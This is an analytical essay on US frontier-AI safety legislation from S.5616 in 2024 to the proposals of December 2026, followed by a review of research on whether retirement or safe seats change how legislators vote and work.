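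## What became of the bill and how later federal proposals compare

Romney and his four colleagues introduced S.5616 on December 19, 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended. Unfinished bills expire with the Congress, so the sponsors must have known that theirs had almost no chance. The Senate record lists only two actions, the bill's introduction and its referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, both on the first day. The committee never held a hearing on it.

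Congress also had a more urgent task, because government funding was due to run out the following night. Romney had told Roll Call in June that Congress was unlikely to act in an election year. He was right, though he didn't introduce his bill until six weeks after the election. He left the Senate on January 3, 2025, the day the bill expired.

### One sponsor on the committee

Moran was the only one of the five sponsors on the Senate Commerce Committee. FedScoop mistakenly reported that all five were members, which would make the committee's inaction more surprising. The committee's *Commerce Committee Announces Subcommittee Memberships* lists Moran as the senior Republican on its aviation subcommittee in that Congress. Hassan had left the committee years earlier, when Roger Wicker became its chairman, according to Land Line's *Wicker, Cantwell take over leadership of Senate Commerce, Science,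 Transportation Committee*. Reed and King worked mainly on defense, and Romney's committees included Foreign Relations and Homeland Security.

The sponsors had little choice about sending the bill to the Senate Commerce Committee, since it would have created an office in the Commerce Department. They had one ally on the committee, and in January 2025 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who favored light regulation of AI, replaced Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, as chair.

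Two advocacy groups had hoped the next Congress would take the bill up. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that it came too late to pass in 2024 but called it "a vital blueprint for action in 2025". MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calling it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". Both groups slightly oversold the bill. ARI credited it with guarding against "misalignment" (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), although the text dealt almost entirely with misuse. The Center for AI Policy promised a team of 50 technical experts, but 50 was the maximum number of posts exempt from civil-service rules.

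There is no clear sign that the remaining sponsors reintroduced the bill or that anyone filed a House version. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), an entry in a tracker of science legislation, lists neither. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, did not mention a successor when it reviewed the main AI proposals in October and December 2026. A successor may still exist, because members of Congress introduce thousands of bills that attract no attention, but it evidently did not become a serious contender.

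### Hawley and Blumenthal try again

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, including model weights and training data. Anyone who released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum under S.5616.

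The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers dangers well beyond weapons and hacking, including loss of control, damage to critical infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties and the labor market. But it gives officials less power over an individual model. The bill contains no express power to ban a model because of its test results, so a developer that cooperated with the tests could release a model that did badly on them. The Energy Department would use what it learned to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

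This order of work is sensible if nobody yet knows how to set a pass mark. Setting one was also the main difficulty with the test in S.5616. The drawback is that the government could not have stopped a dangerous release while it was still preparing its plan.

### The administration starts reviewing models

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in this kind of oversight. In the months before April 2026, it dismissed national security concerns about AI and tried to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in its attitude to that April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

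Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the voluntary 30-day review, disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

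S.5616 would have given companies more protection than the current arrangement, because it listed only a few grounds for a ban and set deadlines for appeals. The public cannot easily tell what standards apply now. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

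The administration has also acted against models already in use, which S.5616 did not clearly allow. It moved quickly both to restrict models and to let them return. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, whereas under the bill the Secretary of Commerce could have taken 90 days just to decide an appeal. But this speed depends on officials' goodwill, and a company that offends them has no timetable to rely on.

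In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The executive branch now has a version of most of what the four senators wanted in 2024, and it also covers loss of control, but no law sets out its powers or binds the next president.

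### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft covers frontier models and many other subjects, including AI-related layoffs, school courses, fraud and liquid cooling for data centers.

The main safety rules in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, these companies would have to write, publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The plan would cover internal use of models, their release and the security of their weights. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release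 it. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the government, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The draft relies on private auditors rather than a government test. Companies would hire these auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, and the government's AI testing center would license them. The auditors would check whether a company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The center would get $100 million a year for three years, whereas S.5616 authorized a one-time $50 million for its review office.

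Private auditing partly answers MIRI's earlier complaint that companies assess their own work. But it brings back the problem of auditors depending on the companies they examine, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The center could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence, but only if it found out. The draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they audited, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

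S.5616 would have let officials forbid a release. The summary of the June draft mentions no such power, only fines of up to $1 million a day and court orders against companies that break the rules. Under the draft, a company might have met its reporting duty by honestly disclosing in a published report that its model was dangerous, then released the model anyway, although its auditor could have found its safety plan inadequate.

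### The dispute over state laws

The most controversial part of the draft was *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. For three years, the draft would have blocked any state law aimed specifically at developing AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and ordinary laws such as those on fraud and negligence would still have applied.

The senators had no reason to address state laws on frontier models in 2024, because none existed. California has since passed SB 53, and New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a House-backed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

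ARI, which had praised S.5616, opposed the June draft. Carson said the draft took "the current floor on state AI legislation" and made it a federal ceiling, according to a Roll Call report republished by ArcaMax. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also objected to preemption. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

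Supporters of preemption argue that companies sell the same model in every state. A developer covered by three state laws has to learn three sets of definitions and deadlines, and the strictest state's law can determine what developers offer nationwide. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law is useful only if it replaces this patchwork, which he considers costly and confusing.

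The burden of complying with several state laws depends on how much they differ. A company that already reports an incident to California within 15 days would have little extra work if it also had to send the report to Illinois. The burden would grow if one state required a test that another state's law made pointless, but no state has yet done this for frontier models. The drawbacks of preemption likewise depend on what replaces the state laws. Safety advocates might benefit from giving up three disclosure laws in return for a federal office that could stop a dangerous release, but under the June draft they would mainly have gotten a fourth disclosure law.

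### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety rules into a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after publishing their draft. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the draft's frontier-oversight core. The sponsors left out the draft's workforce and education programs and its whistleblower protections.

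Like S.5616, the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it covers them regardless of purpose and sorts developers into tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. All developers of frontier models must publish a report on each model and disclose serious incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit, and very large ones must retain an auditor continuously.

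Because a company has to meet both conditions, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would stay in the bottom tier. A start-up that raised $6 billion, spent it all on training, and earned $20 million from a few pilot projects would not have to write a safety plan or hire an auditor, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

The compute threshold is a bigger weakness. The bill lets officials raise it by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. The bill was written in 2026, and most of Anthropic's new models that year used less than 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered them. S.5616 would at least have let officials recommend a lower threshold to Congress.

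#### How the bill defines catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. S.5616 did not cover the last two.

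The FRONTIER Act's definition may be narrower than the senators' test on weapons, because it counts only assistance "not otherwise publicly available". The senators' baseline would also have covered a tool that only gathered scattered public facts for people without expertise. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could argue that every fact in its model's answer was already public, and officials could reply that the personalized explanation was not. A court might have to settle the dispute.

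Auditors would also judge safety differently. A developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Imagine a model that adds $20 billion a year to the economy and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

The model passes because its benefit is twice the expected loss, but many people would refuse a one-in-a-hundred annual chance of such a disaster, whatever the benefit. Under S.5616, reviewers would have considered only whether the safeguards were sufficient, without weighing a model's commercial value against the danger.

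#### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can release a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge the order in court. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

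These orders fill two of the largest gaps in S.5616. They can apply to a model after release, so officials could have acted in the hypothetical case of Heron, whose dangerous advice on nerve agents was discovered on day 200. They can also apply to development and internal use. The maximum fine for defying an order is $10 million a day, which a company with Anthropic's revenue would take in in about 65 minutes, but willful defiance would also be a crime.

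The word "imminent" considerably limits the Secretary's power to issue orders. None of the break-ins of 2026 killed anyone or came close to $1 billion in known damage. Companies might have had to report some of them as incidents, if the models were above the threshold, but the Secretary would have struggled to justify an order. A slower danger, such as a model that steadily makes pathogen design easier, might not look imminent until someone had used it.

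The bill would also limit the government's power by making these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably prevent a repeat of what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, unless officials relied on some other ground, such as keeping technology from a hostile state. This limit is one of the bill's attractions for companies, but a safety advocate might prefer the unwritten system, at least while the officials running it are cautious.

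The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws are narrower than the June draft's, but its summary gives no expiry date for them. The act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, deals only with shutting models down. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new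 bipartisan bill* (2026). The Moran who sponsored the 2024 proposal was Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, not Nathaniel Moran.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The Senate talks and Cantwell's principles

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill of their own and thought they might introduce it in mid-September. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

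This was closer to a fair trade than the June draft, because states would have lost their laws in return for real federal power. It still did not satisfy the safety groups. On September 16, a coalition including ARI, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent testing before both internal and external use, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). By October 9, the senators leading the talks, Republican majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, seemed far from a deal.

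On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill that went much further than the 2024 framework. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The framework had not proposed banning any kind of AI in advance.

Cantwell published her own principles in early October. She called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, and did not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, replied that there would be no national framework unless she got serious about overriding state laws on frontier models. Her views matter more than most because she chaired the Commerce Committee when S.5616 died there, and she is in line to chair it again when Democrats take control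 of the Senate in January 2027. "Constant oversight" suggests that she now wants more than a single check before release, but the principles are too general to compare with a bill.

Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic has had to withdraw two models under export controls, so it has an obvious interest in clearer limits on the government.

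### The bills of December 2026

The three leading proposals by early December were the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had revised, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, and the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff (D-CA) introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

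All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Models and risks | Duty before release | Power to block | Regulator | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
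| S.5616 (2024) | Above 10^26 operations, with a test of purpose; weapons and hacking | Run a government test and send the results | Yes, after a review | Commerce | No preemption | Expired January 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Above 10^26; misuse, loss of control, social harms | Take part in a testing program | Only for failure to comply | Energy | No preemption | Introduced September 2025 |
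| Great American AI Act | Frontier models; catastrophic risks | Publish a report by the time of release | None in the summary | Commerce | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | Above 10^26; weapons, hacking, loss of control | Publish a report by the time of release | Emergency orders | Commerce | Blocks new duties on transparency, audits and incidents | Introduced July 2026 |
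| Senate talks | Not settled | Duty of care | Yes | Not settled | Would override state AI laws | No deal by October 2026 |
| Cantwell's principles | Frontier models | "Constant oversight" | Not settled | Government and independent experts | Not discussed | Published October 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier models | Evaluation by private bodies | Yes | Commerce | Stronger laws survive | Released by December 2026 |
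| MONITOR Act | Frontier models | Get approval | Yes, by refusing approval | Commerce | Stronger laws survive | Introduced December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models; includes loss of control | Pass government tests and meet its standards | Yes, plus emergency orders | Commerce | Stronger laws survive | Draft, December 2026 |

The MONITOR Act brings back the license that the senators proposed in April 2024 and dropped by December. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private organizations would evaluate the models. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that placing independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Hashim and his colleagues think the act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

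The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan dropped preemption, which Beyer and Jacobs had disliked in the first version. She may also have lost her Republican partner, Obernolte, who was still talking with her in December but had not formally joined the new bill.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use, and models would have to meet government standards. Officials would therefore run the tests and judge the results, both of which S.5616 leaves to the developer. The Act would also cover a model such as Heron while only the company's own staff can use it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If a model broke into an unrelated company during a test, as happened several times in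 2026, that company would have a clearer claim for its losses.

The act would also let the government's testing center require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. For example, a company might have to promise not to more than triple its training compute within a year. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. S.5616 had no similar provision. Its reviewers would have judged one finished model at a time, with no limit on how quickly a company moved from one to the next.

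Maloy's support makes the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the three. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy praised the bill for giving companies clear rules and leaving "room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Republicans have more often argued for preempting state laws, so a Republican sponsor who defends those laws helps the bill. Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

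Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, and only the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, the main rules would not apply until July 2028. S.5616 would have been somewhat faster, since its test and standards were due within a year. Both delays are understandable because the agency has to hire experts and write technical rules, but the models it regulates will have changed a great deal by the time it finishes.

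The sponsors also have little time before Congress ends, which is why S.5616 failed. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a month after Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, so he will almost certainly have to introduce it again, though Democrats will control the committees by then.

### Whether later bills descend from S.5616

No later drafter seems to have cited the 2024 bill. Trahan's summaries of the Great American AI Act and the first FRONTIER Act don't mention it, nor does Jacobs's announcement of the SAFE AI Act. On their own, these omissions are weak evidence that the bill had no influence, because politicians rarely use a press release to credit someone else's failed bill. The texts of the later bills are better evidence, and they suggest California as the source for the House bills.

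SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It then lists help with weapons, serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user. The first FRONTIER Act has almost the same numbers and the same list, in the same order. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and the Great American AI Act uses both terms and the same deadline. This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

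The similarities to S.5616 are looser. The first FRONTIER Act would put a new Commerce Department official in charge, as S.5616 would have, but the Secretary would appoint this one without a Senate vote. Both bills set fines of up to $1 million a day. These similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, because Commerce already housed the government's AI testing center and $1 million is a round number. The shared threshold of 10^26 operations is even weaker evidence, because Biden's order had used it before either bill existed.

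Hawley and Blumenthal could build on their own 2023 plan. Jacobs and Lieu were also working on extreme AI risks before S.5616 was introduced. In the spring of 2024 they put a provision into the House version of the annual defense bill that would have kept a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Lieu told Roll Call that June that he and his colleagues were still gathering information on how to stop AI from giving instructions for chemical or biological weapons.

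The MONITOR Act most closely resembles the senators' original idea, since both would require federal permission to release a frontier model. Schiff could have taken this requirement from the framework, from Hawley and Blumenthal, or from the administration's treatment of Anthropic. In the September article, he said he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in California, and had heard about the threat to humankind for years.

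## Whether retirement or a safe seat changes what legislators do

Romney was about to leave the Senate when he introduced S.5616, so voters could not punish him for it at another election. Economists and political scientists have spent decades testing whether legislators behave differently once they no longer face voters, and their results give only limited support to the idea that retirement made him willing to sponsor the bill.

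Much of this research builds on *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), in which the political scientist David Mayhew analyzed members of Congress as if they cared only about winning re-election. One way they try to win is *position taking*, or publicly adopting views that their voters will like. If Mayhew's account is roughly right, a legislator who is retiring or has a safe seat should feel freer to take positions that voters, donors or the party dislike.

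### The electoral cost of a position

A legislator who weighs a measure this way supports it when

B > p × V

B is what the measure is worth to the legislator, including the good it might do and the satisfaction of backing it. V is the value of staying in office, and p is how much supporting the measure raises the chance of losing office.

Suppose a senator values staying in office at 100 and a bill at 2 (these numbers are invented). In a close race, supporting the bill raises the chance of defeat by five percentage points, an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5. That is more than 2, so the senator doesn't support the bill. In a safe seat, the same number of angry voters might raise the chance of defeat by only one point. The expected loss is then 1, and the senator supports the bill. A retiring senator isn't running again, so the expected loss is zero.

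A safe seat therefore reduces the electoral penalty, and retirement removes it. If the bill were worth only 0.5, the retiring senator would still support it but the senator in the safe seat would not.

A senator's electoral risk from supporting a bill is the amount that support adds to the chance of defeat. Even a senator with a 50% chance of losing takes no electoral risk by supporting a bill that no voter hears about. If a bill is popular, supporting it makes defeat less likely, so retirement removes a reason to support it.

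### Safe in November but not in the primary

A senator can lose office in the general election or in the party primary. Suppose a bipartisan bill raises a senator's chance of losing the primary by three percentage points, because some party activists see it as a betrayal. It lowers the chance of losing the general election by only 0.1 points, because the other party hardly ever wins in that state. The bill is then a net loss of about 2.9 on the scale above, even though the seat looks completely safe when comparing the two parties' votes.

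A safe seat can quickly become unsafe. Algara (2024), in *Legislative Effectiveness, Electoral Anticipation, and Garnering Campaign Advantage*, recounts that Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, had no Democratic opponent or primary challenger in 2006. Six years later he lost the Republican primary by 21 percentage points to the state treasurer, who then lost the seat to a Democrat. Algara connects the defeat to a steep fall in Lugar's success at moving bills through Congress, but a single defeat has too many possible causes to confirm that connection.

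Algara found that in Senate primaries from 1980 to 2022, senators who were more effective lawmakers attracted fewer experienced challengers from their own party and were more likely to win renomination. He found no similar effect on general election results. A state's Senate vote now has a correlation above 0.95 with its presidential vote, so a senator's own record can do little to change the result in November. For most senators, an unusual position probably carries the most risk in the primary.

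### Costs that remain after the last election

The simple model leaves out costs that have nothing to do with voters. If C stands for these, the legislator supports the measure when

B > p × V + C

If the bill is still worth 2 and C is 3 for a retiring senator, that senator would refuse to support it, even with no election to lose.

Some of these penalties come from the party. Mayhew thought party leaders put little pressure on members and served them best by leaving them alone. Abramowitz quotes this view in *Mr. Mayhew, Meet Mr. DeLay* (2002), though his title pairs Mayhew with Tom DeLay, a House Republican leader famous for keeping members in line. A retiring senator has no reason to worry about next year's committee seats but still needs colleagues' help to pass anything else before leaving.

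*Voting for a Career* (Egerod, 2017) compared how each of the 259 senators who served between 1992 and 2015 voted in their final two years with how they had voted before. Senators who left by choice and went to work for companies, lobbying firms, universities or other organizations moved toward the political center. Those who simply retired became, if anything, more partisan. Egerod argues that the first group was already trying to please future employers, most of which are closer to the center than senators are. Employers may also have preferred senators who had moderated for other reasons.

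One of his examples is Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican who announced in February 2009 that he would not run again. In his last years in office, Gregg opposed requiring derivatives to be traded on exchanges. He later joined the board of a company that runs exchanges and became an adviser to Goldman Sachs. This does not prove that he took this position to get a job, and he had long opposed a larger government role in the economy. But his case shows why a retiring senator may still have something to lose. A senator who hoped to work in the technology industry would have had a reason to avoid a bill regulating it.

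Family members' careers may also restrain a departing politician. Lott (1990), in *Attendance Rates, Political Shirking, and the Effect of Post-Elective Office Employment*, found that retiring House members' tendency to neglect their duties disappeared completely only when both they and their children went on working in government or lobbying. Dabros, in *Horizon problems in Congress?*, argues that concern for their reputation restrains even members who plan no further career, because people back home dislike opportunism.

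Finally, writing a bill takes months of a senator's and an aide's time, while adding a name to a finished bill takes a few minutes. Near the end of a term, the aides are often looking for new jobs.

### Votes and effort in the last term

Economists call it *shirking* when politicians neglect their work or follow their own views at voters' expense. If elections limit shirking, members of Congress should vote differently once they have decided to leave. Lott (1987), in *Political cheating*, found that whether members faced re-election affected how often they turned up to vote, but not how they voted.

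Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders challenged this in "Severing the Electoral Connection" (2000), which reported that departing House members did change how they voted. In "Shirking in the Contemporary Congress" (2004), Carson, Crespin and colleagues re-estimated their model with an adjustment for differences between Congresses, and the effect disappeared. Rothenberg and Sanders replied that the adjustment should allow for votes being more erratic in some Congresses than in others, and that the effect returned when it did.

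Their reply combined members who were retiring with members who were leaving the House to run for statewide office. Crespin, Carson and Jenkins, in *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress Redux*, separated the two groups again, using the same method and 998 observations from the early and mid-1990s. The change in voting was statistically significant among members seeking statewide office (p = 0.026) but not among retirees (p = 0.078). Members seeking statewide office still had to please voters, now across a whole state instead of a district, so their change in voting is evidence that elections affect behavior, not that freedom from elections does.

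The retirees' result does not show that retirement has no effect. Crespin and colleagues estimated that retirees' positions moved 0.017 more than other members' on a scale that runs from −1 (very liberal) to +1 (very conservative), with a standard error of 0.012. The usual 95% interval is:

0.017 ± 1.96 × 0.012 ≈ −0.007 to 0.041

The data are compatible with retirement having little or no effect on how the average member behaves, and hard to reconcile with a large effect.

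A study of retirees might still miss a real effect. Members usually decide to retire before they announce it, so their behavior may have changed before a researcher starts looking. Voters may also have removed the members whose views differed most from their own, leaving long-serving members with few unpopular opinions to reveal. Schönenberger (2024), in *Out of Office, Out of Step?*, avoided both problems by studying House members who had sought reelection. After a November election, defeated members keep their seats until January and vote on the same bills as their reelected colleagues. Schönenberger compared narrow losers with narrow winners from the same party, before and after the election.

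The losers moved about 0.1 toward their own party's extreme on the same −1 to +1 scale, and missed 4.5 percentage points more votes. The effect was larger among members whose races had been forecast to be close, which suggests that they had been moderating their positions to keep their seats. This is good evidence that elections restrain some members. But it covers two months in the careers of people in competitive districts, so it is weak evidence about a senator who chose to retire from a safe seat.

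The losers in Schönenberger's study and the retirees in Egerod's both moved away from the other party, if they moved at all. Freedom from voters therefore does not by itself make a politician more likely to join a bipartisan effort such as S.5616. It lets members follow their own views, and a few of them may be strongly worried about AI.

State legislatures offer a further test because some have term limits, so members don't choose when to leave. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022) compared legislators' final terms with their own earlier terms, relative to changes among colleagues who could still run. As Schönenberger notes, they found less effort but no shift in how liberal or conservative the legislators' votes were. Members in their final term missed about 12.7% of votes, versus about 10% for others, introduced roughly 6% fewer bills, and did less committee work. Schönenberger suggests that votes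 may have stayed the same because few people follow state legislatures closely enough to hold even members who can run again to account for their votes.

Aidt and Shvets (2011) found a similar decline in seven states, where legislators brought less state money to their districts when they could not run again. Algara's figures show a similar pattern in the U.S. Senate, where members seeking re-election were more effective in the last two years of their terms than retiring members. The evidence on effort is fairly consistent, and it suggests that a retiring senator is less likely to write a new bill.

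### Senators close to an election

Every House member is within two years of the next election, but only about a third of senators are at any time, so senators' votes can be compared by how soon their terms end. *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2014) used this difference to study 29 House and Senate votes on free-trade bills between 1973 and 2005. Senators in the last two years of a term were about 10 percentage points less likely to support free trade than other senators.

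The gap could have reflected differences between the senators who were up for election and the others, so Conconi and colleagues also compared the same senators at different points in their terms and found a gap of about nine points. Some senators, including Jack Reed, who later co-wrote the framework, voted for at least one trade bill early in a term but never for one in the two years before an election.

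The gap disappeared among senators who were retiring or held safe seats, as it should if fear of voters caused it. The Senate voted on two trade bills after a November election but before the new members arrived, and no senator who had just lost voted against either one. S.5616 was also introduced between an election and the arrival of new members, but it never came to a vote.

The safe-seat result is of limited use because Conconi and colleagues counted a seat as safe only if the senator had last won by more than 60 percentage points, such as 81% to 19%. Under 5% of their observations, or roughly 60 individual votes, met that test. A senator who won 65% to 35% would not count, with a margin of 30 points, though most people would call the seat safe. Lugar's 2006 victory easily passed the test, but he lost his next primary.

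Iaryczower, Meirowitz and Lopez-Moctezuma (2022), in *Career Concerns and the Dynamics of Electoral Accountability*, give a more gradual measure by estimating how much each senator cared about policy and how much about keeping the job. They tracked 102 senators through 132 re-election campaigns between 2000 and 2014, using monthly polls, Senate votes and television advertising spending, and inferred these priorities from how each senator responded to good and bad polls.

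Iaryczower and colleagues then calculated how far each senator would move from their own preferred position toward the one that would win the most votes, where 0% means ignoring voters and 100% means fully adopting the vote-winning position. The average senator moved 26% of the way in a competitive race and 14% with a large lead. A safe seat thus cut responsiveness by nearly half, though responsiveness was modest even in competitive races. They also cite Griffin (2006) as evidence that representatives respond more to voters in close elections.

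Individual senators differed much more in how far they moved toward the winning position than safe and competitive races did. In competitive races, the quarter of senators who cared most about their careers moved about 73% of the way, while the quarter who cared least moved less than 5%. These estimates depend on a model of how senators weigh their choices, so they are less direct than a count of votes, but they fit the finding that retirement changes most members' positions very little.

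### Why a signature costs less than a vote

Senators never had to vote on S.5616, so its supporters only put their names on it. Under Senate practice, the first senator named on a bill is its only sponsor and the others are cosponsors, with no limit on their number (Congressional Research Service, *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills*, 2023). Romney was therefore the sponsor, and his four colleagues were cosponsors.

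In a recorded vote, every senator must vote yes, vote no or be listed as absent, and an opponent can use any of these in an advertisement. Cosponsoring is voluntary, and a senator who declines usually has nothing to explain. Most bills die in committee, so a cosponsor rarely has to answer for a law's effects. However, a cosponsor cannot blame party leaders for forcing the choice.

*Cosponsoring Legislation in the U.S. Congress* (Campbell, 1982) examined who cosponsored bills in the Congress of 1977 and 1978. The typical senator cosponsored 131 bills, though one cosponsored only 24 and another 285. One cosponsorship among so many seldom attracts attention unless somebody publicizes it.

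Campbell found that senators with narrower electoral margins cosponsored more bills, which suggests that they did not see cosponsoring as politically risky. Senators about to face voters also cosponsored more, with a median of 146 bills compared with 121 for other senators. In the House, the margin made no significant difference. Campbell explains that senators can mention their cosponsorship in letters to a particular group of voters, and that their larger and more varied states contain more such groups.

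Campbell counted all bills together, so his result does not show that insecure senators cosponsor controversial ones. He thought a member would be unwise to cosponsor a bill that was controversial back home. The type of controversy probably matters too. In the House, members in vulnerable seats have tended to sponsor fewer bills than safe members on subjects that divide the parties neatly, but not on subjects that cut across party lines. Extreme AI risk cut across party lines in 2024, when both Republicans and Democrats were writing bills about it.

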